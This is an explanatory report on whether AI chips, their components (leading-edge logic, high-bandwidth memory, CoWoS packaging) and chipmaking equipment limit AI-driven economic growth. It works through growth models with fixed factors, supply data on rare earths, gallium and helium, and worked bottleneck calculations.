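# Chips and Chipmaking Equipment as Bottlenecks to AI-Driven Growth

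## What goes into an AI chip, and what economists mean by a bottleneck

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models, packaged with the memory that supplies its data. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and AMD and Amazon design others. Every use of AI, from a chatbot's answer to a software agent's day of work, occupies some of these chips for a time. For a given set of models, the number of chips in operation therefore limits how much work AI can do.

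Economists who study AI-driven growth tend to regard that cap as temporary. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) expect microchips and the equipment for making them to be bottlenecks in the short term, but call both "clearly reproducible", meaning that companies can build more. If money can buy more chips and factories, in what sense do they limit growth? The answer depends partly on how companies make a chip and partly on what economists mean by capital and by a bottleneck.

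### From silicon wafer to data centre

*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists three critical components in an AI chip. They are leading-edge logic (the circuits that do the calculating, made with the most advanced processes), high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which is shipping in late 2026, has all three.

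Nvidia designs Rubin but does not manufacture it. *How microchips are made*, an introduction by the Dutch lithography machine maker ASML, calls such designers "fabless" (a fab is a chip factory). Foundries make chips under contract for other companies, while Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. Nvidia's foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, which Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's advanced logic production.

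TSMC starts from a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the process that follows. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects light through a mask that holds the pattern for one layer, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist. The light alters the resist so that developing and etching can remove the unwanted parts, leaving a pattern of channels. In some layers, another machine fires ions into the silicon to adjust how well it conducts electricity. The cycle repeats for each layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML, and they must line up with nanometre precision.

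The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes EUV machines, as the trade news site Evertiq (2025) notes. Older deep-ultraviolet machines print the coarser layers. When the last layer is complete, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. A Rubin GPU contains two large compute dies and, by Nvidia's count, 336 billion transistors.

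Dies that calculate quickly are of little use if data reaches them slowly, so memory matters a great deal. HBM is DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with its dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks, which together hold up to 288 gigabytes.

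TSMC then does the packaging, using a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It places the logic dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies are made about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before. If the memory has not arrived by then, the finished logic dies cannot be packaged until it does.

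Packaged chips are built into servers, which are then installed in data centres. Nvidia's standard Rubin system is a rack the size of a large refrigerator, with 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, that Nvidia is shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, which amounts to more than 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks of HBM. Nvidia and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn also plan to supply ready-to-install containers that hold seven racks each. A data centre also needs network switches, storage, cooling, a power supply and a building, all of which Epoch AI leaves out of its accounts of the chip itself. These can run short too, but a shortage of electrical transformers is a different problem from a shortage of chips.

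### Production functions, stocks and flows

A production function relates inputs to output. Economists write its simplest form as Y = F(K, L), where Y is what an economy produces in a year, L is labour and K is capital. Capital means the machines, buildings and other equipment, including AI chips, that people make in order to produce something else.

Capital wears out and companies replace it, so the models need a second rule, for accumulation:

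next year's K = this year's K − depreciation + investment

Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 chips, loses a tenth of them each year to failure and obsolescence, and buys 30,000 new ones. It ends the year with 120,000. If its suppliers double their deliveries to 60,000, it ends with 150,000. Deliveries have doubled, and the company has only a quarter more chips than it would have had otherwise. (A tenth is the yearly rate that Korinek and Suh use for capital in general; chips may well lose their value faster.)

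The example depends on the difference between a stock and a flow. A stock is a quantity at one moment, such as the chips now installed in data centres, and a flow is a quantity per unit of time, such as 1,000 racks a month. AI runs on the stock, but news about chip supply is mostly about the flow. A sudden jump in the flow takes time to show up in the stock.

In Korinek and Suh's model, investment is whatever households do not consume, and each unit of output saved becomes a unit of capital directly and without delay. This is a standard simplification and a reasonable one over decades. Over two or three years, it leaves out the bottleneck, because AI chips have to be made in fabs, and the existing fabs can process only a limited number of wafers, however many chips buyers want and can fund.

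### Automation as a shift of tasks

The same models connect chips with growth by dividing all production into tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, define automation as switching a task from labour to capital. Within a single task the two are perfect substitutes, meaning that a machine or a person can do it, and the firm picks whichever is cheaper. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine would need. Either capital or labour can do tasks below a certain threshold, which rises with technical progress, and only labour can do the rest.

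Whether a firm automates a task depends as much on the AI system's cost as on its ability. If a clerk earning $30 an hour takes ten minutes to process an insurance form, each form costs the insurer $5 in wages. Suppose an AI system can process the same form with an hour of one chip's time. The insurer automates if that hour rents for $3, but keeps the clerk if a shortage pushes the rent to $6, even though the AI system is as capable as before.

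The quantity of capital matters even more for the economy as a whole. In one example by Korinek and Suh, an economy starts with equal amounts of capital and labour and no automation. Automating every task doubles its output. In a second example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, and full automation multiplies output by eleven. Once machines can do everything, output is proportional to capital plus labour, so it rises from 1 to 1 + 1 in the first case and from 1 to 10 + 1 in the second. The technology is equally good in both cases, but the second economy has more equipment to run it on.

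### Bottlenecks and substitution

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output, so that more of the other inputs adds little. Ignoring its smaller parts, a Rubin GPU needs two compute dies, eight HBM stacks and one CoWoS package. Suppose that in one quarter (the numbers are invented) suppliers deliver 1,000,000 dies, 3,200,000 HBM stacks and 450,000 packages. There are enough dies for 500,000 GPUs, packages for 450,000 and HBM stacks for 400,000, so Nvidia can finish 400,000. Another 100,000 dies would not increase that number. Another 800,000 HBM stacks, enough for 100,000 GPUs, would add only 50,000 because packaging would become the new bottleneck.

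A whole economy can have a bottleneck too, and the input that limits growth changes over time. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes land as the bottleneck of agrarian societies: population grew until the land could feed no more people, and labour was cheap. Industrialisation brought machines that people could keep accumulating, so labour became the scarce input and wages rose a great deal.

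A related idea is called "weak links". *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the formal version of this idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the defective gasket involved in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In an extreme case given by Jones and Tonetti, an economy performs an infinite amount of every task except one. Total output then equals the amount of that one task, and it is lower still if the other tasks are plentiful but finite.

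In Jones and Tonetti's model, the weak links are mostly tasks that people still do, because human productivity improves slowly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, where a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. More chips would not remove that limit. A chip shortage limits tasks that AI can already do, because there is not enough hardware to do them at scale. Both kinds of limit can hold back growth, but they need largely different remedies.

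Real recipes are seldom completely fixed. Economists measure the flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, firms reduce the ratio in which they use it by about σ%. A common production function with this property, for two inputs of equal weight, is

Y = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 0 the formula reduces to the fixed recipe, in which output equals the scarcer input, and at σ = 1 it becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how output changes as capital grows and labour stays at 1.

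| Elasticity σ | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 |

If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of capital can raise; with σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 2. If σ is above 1, the plentiful input can replace the scarce one indefinitely. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Young (2025) of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, and Korinek and Suh set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 in their simulations. Neither number applies to the parts of a chip. How far a designer can substitute between memory and logic is an engineering question, and some evidence on it has emerged in 2026.

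TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reports that Nvidia decided in June to halve the memory that serves the general-purpose processor on each Vera Rubin module. Suppliers' preliminary plans for 2027 allotted Nvidia too little of that memory, so it chose to ship more modules with less memory on each. By August, Nvidia was also considering less HBM for the next GPU in the line, Rubin Ultra. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) lists designs with eight memory dies per stack as well as the original twelve, though Nvidia had not yet made a final decision. With eight dies per stack, the same supply of dies would fill 50% more stacks. Each stack would hold a third less, assuming dies of equal capacity, leaving less room on every GPU for large models and long documents. Substitution therefore eases the shortage but reduces what each chip can do.

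### Chips, fabs and the machines inside fabs

Discussions of AI and growth often fail to distinguish three kinds of capital. Korinek and Suh, for instance, put "fabs" in brackets after "semiconductor fabrication equipment", as if the two were the same. In the chip industry, a fab is the whole plant, including the building, its clean rooms and the machines that process the wafers. Chipmaking equipment means only those machines, which TSMC buys from other companies. Li names Lam Research among the makers of etching systems, and ASML supplies the lithography machines.

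| Kind of capital | Who makes or builds it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | TSMC and the memory makers, largely to the designs of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | Computation |
| Fabs | TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Processed wafers, and from them chips |
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML, Lam Research and other toolmakers | The capacity of a fab to process wafers |

The accumulation rule applies to each row separately, but the rows depend on one another. The stock of machines in the fabs sets the yearly flow of chips, and the toolmakers' own plants set the yearly flow of machines. A cloud company that wants twice as many chips this year can outbid its rivals, but this adds few chips to the total. To raise the total, a chipmaker has to equip more clean-room space. According to ASML, most chipmakers allow at most ten particles between 100 and 200 nanometres in size per cubic metre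 of clean-room air. A chipmaker needs both the clean room and the lithography machines before it can produce any chips there.

Epoch AI reports that large customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines from ASML. These customers have the money and are trying to buy a place in a supply chain that starts well before the memory fab. ASML builds its machines in its own clean rooms at Veldhoven in the Netherlands, where it relies on what Silicon Canals, a technology news site, describes as thousands of interdependent technologies from Europe, the United States and Asia.

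## Why chips and fabs count as reproducible capital

The customers who offer to pay for SK Hynix's new machines assume that more investment will eventually bring more chips. Korinek and Suh make the same assumption when they classify inputs. They define "capital" as everything that people can accumulate, including compute, robots, power plants and factories. Fixed factors are inputs whose total supply nobody can increase, such as land, space, minerals and solar radiation. The raw materials in chips, such as certain rare earth minerals, are fixed factors. Korinek and Suh suggest that the ultimate scarcity in the longer term may be of matter or energy.

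Chips and land differ in how their supply responds to high prices. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's GB200 chip, which then cost around $60,000, partly because few factories could make it. Korinek was "certain" that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years. High chip prices help pay for more chip factories, whereas high land prices encourage developers to use land better by building skyscrapers but don't give the city more land.

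### Land, labour and the time scale

Economists have not always grouped inputs the same way. Korinek divides economic history into ages and writes a production function for each. In the table, A is the level of technology and F is the rule that combines the inputs.

| Age | Output | What people could multiply | What was scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian (before industrialisation) | A × F(land, labour) | Labour | Land |
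| Industrial | A × F(capital, labour) | Capital | Labour |
| After AGI | A × F(capital, labour + machines) | Capital and machines | No input in this simple version |

In the Malthusian age, each extra farmer on the same land added less food than the one before, which kept wages at subsistence. Industrialisation then made labour the scarce input. Output in advanced countries has since risen about twentyfold, and wages have risen roughly in parallel. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, would change the pattern again. Korinek assumes that capable robots would follow soon after, so that machines could replace labour everywhere and people could keep building more machines.

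Labour is classed as reproducible in the first row and fixed in the second, though people are no harder to raise in an industrial economy than in an agrarian one. Korinek explains that labour in the Malthusian age was reproducible "on the relevant time scales". Korinek and Suh add in a footnote that economists treated labour as fixed in the Industrial Age because raising people took so long compared with everything else that was changing. Skills still counted as reproducible because a worker can acquire them in a few years.

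Whether an input is reproducible depends on the period considered. A finished chip ships about 16 weeks after its logic die is made, and over those weeks the supply of new AI chips is nearly as fixed as the supply of land. Over several decades, chips are about as reproducible as anything in the economy. The difficult cases lie in between. If AI systems learn to do many new tasks within two or three years and new fabs take longer than that to build, chips would limit growth as labour did in the Industrial Age. Korinek and Suh's argument does not rule this out, because they call chips reproducible without saying how quickly more can be made.

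### Tasks, a threshold and two regions

Korinek and Suh's full model replaces the general rule F with a large number of tasks. Its production function has the same form as the one for capital and labour in the previous section:

Y = A × [∫ y(i)^r dΦ(i)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here y(i) is how much of a task of complexity i the economy performs, and Φ(i) is the share of tasks with complexity of at most i. The integral adds up the tasks. σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and it is below 1.

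The automation index I marks the limit of what machines can do. With k(i) for the capital and l(i) for the labour that firms assign to a task,

y(i) = k(i) + l(i) for tasks below I

y(i) = l(i) for tasks at or above I

The simulations start with one unit of labour, 4.6 units of capital and machines that can do 60.8% of tasks. Firms spread the capital evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets 4.6/0.608, or about 7.6 units. Workers do the remaining 39.2%, with about 2.6 units of labour for each task. Labour is scarcer than capital, so an additional unit of labour is worth more than an additional unit of capital. The paper's parameters (σ = 0.5 and A = 0.5) give a wage of 1.40 and a return of 0.16 on each unit of capital. Korinek and Suh call this region 1.

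Now suppose that AI improves while the capital stock stays the same. The capital has to cover more tasks, and the workers crowd into fewer. The two become equally scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), which is 4.6/5.6, or 82%. Past that threshold the economy is in region 2, where some workers do automated tasks alongside machines. A worker and a unit of capital are then interchangeable at the margin and earn the same amount. Output is simply

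Y = A × (K + L)

and both the wage and the return on capital equal A, or 0.5. The wage has fallen by almost two thirds, although output has risen from 2.1 to 2.8.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. Raising capital from 4.6 to 46 units would move it to 98%. Firms can therefore keep the economy in region 1, where labour is scarce and wages are high, by adding capital faster than machines take over tasks. All capital is alike in this version of the model, so a lorry can substitute for a chip. In an extension, Korinek and Suh treat compute as specific capital, which may earn very high returns until there is enough of it.

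Growth in region 2 continues indefinitely. Each additional unit of capital adds 0.5 to yearly output, however many units already exist, and households keep investing as long as the return exceeds 0.14, which covers 10% depreciation and a 4% discount for waiting. With the paper's parameters, output eventually grows by 18% a year. An economy can grow this way when every input except labour is reproducible and machines can replace labour.

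### Adding an input that nobody can make

To see what scarcity would do, Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor M, for minerals or matter:

Y = A × [tasks]^α × M^(1−α)

The bracket stands for the combined output of all the tasks, and the owners of M receive a share 1 − α of total income. Lemma 8 in the paper shows that the automation threshold stays where it was. In region 2, however, the wage and the return on capital are no longer constant:

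w = R = α × A × (M/(K + L))^(1−α)

As capital accumulates, each unit has less of M to work with, just as each extra farmer had less land. The return on capital falls to 0.14, at which point households replace worn-out capital but add no more. In this outcome, described by Proposition 10, capital stops growing at a finite level, K*, and the wage falls to the same 0.14 that a unit of capital earns.

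The proposition holds even if some tasks always remain for people, provided the automated share approaches 100%. Without a fixed factor, wages could rise forever if automation were slow enough for capital to stay ahead. But a fixed factor stops capital from growing past K*, while automation continues and eventually catches up.

How much capital can the economy accumulate first? Rearranging the formula for the return gives

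K* + L = M × (αA/(ρ + δ))^(1/(1−α))

where ρ is the discount rate and δ is depreciation. In the paper's example, M receives 10% of income, so α is 0.9. If M is set to 1, the right-hand side becomes (0.45/0.14)^10, or about 118,000. The starting capital stock was 4.6. Capital could grow more than 25,000-fold before the fixed factor stopped it, which would take about 60 years even at 18% a year. With a 5% share for M, the limit would be about 41 billion.

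These numbers depend heavily on M = 1, because K* + L rises in proportion to M. In Korinek and Suh's simulation with a 10% share, wages peak after about 10 years and the economy enters region 2 after 25. M = 1 cannot produce that result with the parameters above. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, as in the paper's traditional scenario, machines can do about 70% of tasks by year 25. To be in region 2 then, the economy would need a capital stock half its starting size. But at that size a unit of capital would return about 0.40, so households would be adding capital quickly. The simulation's result requires a much smaller M, around 0.00003, or a lower level of technology.

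The calculation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between M and everything else, which keeps M's share of income at 10% however scarce it becomes. A comparison with energy use suggests that this assumption is generous. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) notes that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew in proportion to capital, a 5,000-fold expansion of capital would use nearly all of that sunlight, and capital would then be at about a fifth of K*.

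A lower elasticity makes the fixed factor bind much sooner. In each case calculated below, machines can already do every task, K + L starts at 5.6, and M initially receives 10% of income.

| Elasticity between M and other inputs | K + L when growth stops | Multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118,000 | 21,000 |
| 0.9 | 3,500 | 630 |
| 0.8 | 590 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 7 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, M's share of income rises from 10% to 45% by the time growth stops, so a small share today is weak evidence that an input will stay unimportant.

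Trammell and Korinek consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. They cite an estimate by Eden and Kuruc that less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, and that this share is not rising appreciably. If resources were hard to replace and their supply had lagged behind the rest of the economy, the share should have risen. It has not risen appreciably, which suggests that mining and drilling have kept pace so far. Many industries still depend on these resources. According to the US Geological Survey, American industries that rely on nonfuel minerals produced $4.09 trillion of output in 2025, more than an eighth of the economy.

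Korinek and Suh hold technology (A) constant, so growth ends at K*. Trammell and Korinek let A rise at a steady rate and find that the fixed factor then slows growth but does not end it. Output grows at the same rate as A divided by the fixed factor's share of income. With a 5% share, technical progress of 1% a year would support growth of 20% a year. Before automation, when capital receives about a third of income, the same progress supports growth of about 1.5% a year. Wages still stagnate in the long run, even when technology improves labour and capital equally.

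### Are the raw materials for chips really fixed?

M is the same every year, which describes land and sunlight well. Minerals are different because miners can extract a given tonne of ore only once. Each year's supply depends on mines and refineries, which are reproducible capital. Even the known stock in the ground can grow. The Congressional Research Service report *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* gives the USGS definition of a resource as a deposit that is economic to extract now or potentially. Better technology or higher prices can therefore turn ordinary rock into a resource.

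A rough test is to divide the known stock by a year's output. For rare earths, USGS (2026) estimates reserves, the part of the resource that companies could extract economically today. For gallium, Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates the amount contained in bauxite, the ore of aluminium. For helium, Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, gives figures for identified resources in the United States and elsewhere.

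| Material | World output in 2025 | Known stock | Years at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | 390,000 tonnes | More than 85 million tonnes | More than 215 |
| Gallium | 900 tonnes | More than 1 million tonnes | More than 1,100 |
| Helium | 190 million cubic metres | 39.8 billion cubic metres | About 210 |

None of these is about to run out at present rates of use, but explosive growth would make them run out much sooner. If consumption grew by 18% a year, the known rare earths and helium would last about 22 years and the gallium about 32, unless users found substitutes, recycled more or turned to poorer deposits. Over the next few years, mines, refineries, shipping and export rules will limit supply.

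#### Rare earths

Chipmakers use rare earths in the cerium oxide that polishes wafers, in the yttrium compounds that protect the inside of etching chambers, and in the magnets of many motors in their machines. These elements are more common than their name suggests. USGS's *Rare Earths Statistics and Information* lists cerium as the 25th most abundant of 78 common elements in the Earth's crust, at 60 parts per million. Even thulium and lutetium, the least abundant rare earths, are present at about 0.5 parts per million. Deposits rich enough to mine are less common. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rare earths should not hold back growth permanently as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them. The geology supports this view, which is more optimistic than Korinek and Suh's description of rare earths as irreproducible.

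In the short term, the difficulty is that one country produces most of the supply. China mined 270,000 of the 390,000 tonnes of rare earths produced in 2025, or 69%, but has at most 52% of the reserves. In November 2026, it extended a pause on its rare earth export curbs by only two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*), so buyers cannot rely on the present terms for long.

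Other countries are responding with investment. USGS (2026) reports that an Australian producer plans to build a plant in Malaysia to separate heavy rare earths, the less abundant group that includes dysprosium and terbium. It also reports a $465 million loan from the US government's development finance agency to expand a mine in Brazil. Both projects would add reproducible capital to a supply that Korinek and Suh treat as fixed.

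#### Gallium and germanium

AI processors are mostly silicon, but the systems around them also use gallium. It goes into laser diodes, light detectors and some integrated circuits, including circuits for high-performance computers. According to Schnebele, gallium has no effective substitute in many defence uses, but silicon and other materials are alternatives in some commercial ones.

Bauxite contains only about 50 parts per million of gallium, which refiners recover as a by-product of making alumina for the aluminium industry. At that concentration, 18 million tonnes of bauxite would contain as much gallium as the world produced in 2025, and the industry mines far more bauxite than that each year. Most of the gallium goes to waste because few refineries have the equipment to recover it.

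That equipment can expand quickly. World capacity for primary gallium rose from 1,100 tonnes a year in 2024, according to USGS (2025), to 1,700 tonnes in 2025, according to Schnebele. Almost all of the increase was in China, which already made 99% of the world's primary gallium. China's dominance has little to do with geology. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) contrasts China's share of gallium production, up to 98% in 2023, with its much smaller shares of mineral reserves, such as 20% for zinc ore.

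The Chinese government has used this position, introducing export controls on gallium in August 2023 and banning exports to the United States in December 2024. The average price of American gallium imports rose by about 30% in 2025, to $580 a kilogram. But the quantity imported more than doubled, from 11 to 25 tonnes, with the ban in force until November. American users consume about 19 tonnes a year, so they could still get enough gallium, though at a higher price.

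China then suspended the ban for a year. On 24 November 2026, three days before the suspension was due to end, the commerce ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension also covers germanium, which manufacturers use in optical fibre and some transistors.

Germanium prices had reacted more strongly to the earlier controls. USGS (2025) reports that Chinese exports of germanium metal in the year through August 2024 were 55% lower than in the same period of 2023. The European price rose from $1,550 to $2,950 a kilogram between January and September 2024. American buyers also had suppliers outside China. USGS's *Germanium* (2026) attributes 41% of U.S. imports to Belgium and 23% to China.

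Refiners outside China have been slow to add gallium capacity, even though the metal is in the ore and prices have risen, partly because the market is tiny. At the American import price, the world's gallium output in 2025 would be worth about $520 million. Atlantic Alumina, a refiner in Louisiana, plans to recover 50 tonnes a year from its waste, more than twice American consumption. AL Circle's *US gallium strategy* quotes the economist Ian Lange on the danger of oversupply: "The market is so small it would crash." The same article puts American production costs more than 20% above China's. A private investor would face the risk of both low prices and the return of Chinese supply. The US government has taken a $150 million stake in Atlantic Alumina's expansion.

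#### High-purity quartz

Wafers begin as silicon that crystal growers melt in quartz crucibles. The quartz has to be extremely pure because impurities in the crucible can pass into the silicon. Quartz is one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust, but few deposits are pure enough. The best-known are around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene stopped production in September 2024. The hurricane did not harm the quartz in the ground, and producers restarted within weeks. Manufacturers can also make synthetic quartz from silicon compounds, usually at a higher cost. Suitable deposits and purification plants are scarce, but the plants are reproducible capital.

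#### Helium

Helium comes closer than the others to a true fixed factor. Chipmakers use it to cool wafers during production. Companies obtain it mainly as a by-product of natural gas, so output depends partly on decisions about gas. Refiners can, at least in principle, recover gallium from old devices, but helium that escapes into the air is effectively lost because nobody can economically recover it from the atmosphere, and some of it eventually drifts into space.

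Helium supply fell sharply in 2026 because of war and export controls, not because there was less helium underground. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium in 2025. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz during its war with Israel and the United States, and Iranian strikes damaged infrastructure in Qatar. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April (St. John 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). China followed in July with a temporary export ban, which *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao 2026) interprets as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last.

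Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, was badly exposed because nearly 88% of its rare gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more of these gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

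The loss of Qatari helium does not seem to have stopped chip production. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (November 2026) puts the loss at about 30% of world supply. The chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. SK Hynix had said there was "almost no chance" that the shortage would affect it, but it said so early in the crisis, when its stocks were full. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, reported that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

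Goodin estimates that semiconductor plants, fibre optics and other controlled-atmosphere processes together account for 17% of American helium use. Party balloons, airships and other lifting uses account for another 17%. Chipmakers can get through an unavoidable global shortage if they can pay more than those users. Replacing helium is harder. The physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that neon could do the job but might cost 10,000 times as much.

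Equipment is a cheaper way to deal with limited helium. Closed-loop systems capture helium after use and purify it for reuse, and Goodin notes that they are becoming more common. Six new helium operations opened in the United States in 2025, and Blue Spruce Operating plans another plant in Wyoming. Recycling systems and new plants are both reproducible capital. Recycling lets chipmakers use the remaining helium more slowly, and new plants let them reach more of it, though neither adds to the amount underground.

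## Logic, memory and packaging: which component limits chip output

Shortages of logic, HBM and packaging have reduced the output of AI chips in 2026, but raw material shortages do not seem to have. The scarcest of the three components sets the number of finished chips, as in the earlier Rubin example.

### A worked example

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is a convenient example because it has only one logic die. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* lists the die's area as 814 square millimetres and describes six memory positions around it. In the standard version, five positions hold HBM stacks and the sixth holds blank silicon for structural support. Each position measures about 11 by 11 millimetres, so the die and the six positions together need an interposer of roughly 1,600 square millimetres.

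| Component | Needed for one chip | Assumed yield of one wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | One die of 814 mm² | 42 working dies (60 fit on the wafer and 70% work) |
| Memory | Five HBM stacks | Not needed, as supply is counted in stacks |
| Packaging | About 1,600 mm² of interposer | 28 packages |

The number of finished chips is then the packaging yield multiplied by the smallest of three numbers:

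- logic wafers × 42
- HBM stacks ÷ 5
- packaging wafers × 28

Suppose that in one quarter Nvidia can buy 30,000 logic wafers, 5.5 million HBM stacks and 35,000 packaging wafers. These quantities are invented, but the table's 98% packaging yield is in line with Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*.

| Supplies | Chips the logic allows | Chips the HBM allows | Chips the packaging allows | Finished chips |
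|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,260,000 | 1,100,000 | 980,000 | 960,000 |
| 50% more packaging | 1,260,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,470,000 | 1,078,000 |
| 50% more packaging and 50% more HBM | 1,260,000 | 1,650,000 | 1,470,000 | 1,235,000 |

Packaging is the bottleneck at first. When TSMC adds 50% more packaging capacity, chip output rises by only 12% because HBM becomes the new limit. When memory makers then add 50% more HBM, output rises by about another 15% and logic becomes the limit. A failed package wastes the die and memory inside it, so packaging failures reduce the output that logic, memory and packaging can each support by the same proportion, and do not change which one is the bottleneck.

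A new chip design can also change which component limits output. If Nvidia filled the sixth position with a working stack, the original 5.5 million stacks would be enough for only 917,000 chips. Memory would then be scarcer than packaging, even though no supplier had cut its deliveries. Nvidia has in fact increased the memory on each chip. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, the later H200 has 141 and the Blackwell-generation B300 has 288.

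### How Epoch AI estimates who uses what

Chip designers do not publish how many wafers or HBM stacks they buy. Epoch AI estimates these quantities for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by starting from the number of chips each company sells and working backwards:

share of supply = (chips made × component per chip) ÷ total supply of the component

The number of chips made is larger than the number sold. Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips that it could not sell to China after the United States tightened its export rules in April 2025, and those chips had still used wafers and memory. Epoch AI therefore adds unsold stock to the number sold. It also dates each component to when TSMC finished the wafer or began the packaging, which is weeks before the chip ships.

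Total supply is harder to estimate, and the method differs by component. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nanometre wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of the market. For CoWoS, Epoch AI uses industry analysts' year-end capacity estimates and assumes steady growth between them. For HBM, it divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share.

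Each step adds some error. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for TSMC's 3 nanometre shipments in 2025 are between 4% and 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Estimates for CoWoS agree more closely. J.P. Morgan estimates that Nvidia used 192,000 wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates 187,000. Epoch AI is more confident in its annual totals than in any single quarter, because a wrong guess about timing moves chips from one quarter to the next but mostly leaves the year's total unchanged.

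### Packaging was tightest first, then memory

By these estimates, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a year later, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. These figures combine two versions of CoWoS. Unused stock of the older version built up in mid-2025, while the version that joins Blackwell's two logic dies stayed scarce.

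HBM became scarcer over the same months. The four designers used about two thirds of the supply in 2024, 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. They were making more chips, and each new chip needed more memory. Chinese buyers also dropped out of the market. According to Epoch AI, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls blocked those sales.

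The 97% share for HBM is weaker evidence of a shortage than the 99% share for CoWoS, because Epoch AI measures the supply of CoWoS by capacity and the supply of HBM by sales. A 99% share of capacity means that the packaging lines were full. But if only AI chips used HBM, AI's share of sales would be close to 100% even in a glut. The memory makers' statements to investors are better evidence. In October 2025, SK Hynix said that its capacity for HBM and ordinary memory was "virtually sold out" through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). It expected HBM to remain tight in 2027.

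Spending on components rose sharply, and most of the increase went to the memory makers.

| Spending by the four designers | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | $19.4 billion |
| CoWoS | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Other parts, such as circuit boards | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | $2.5 billion |
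| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | $30.1 billion |

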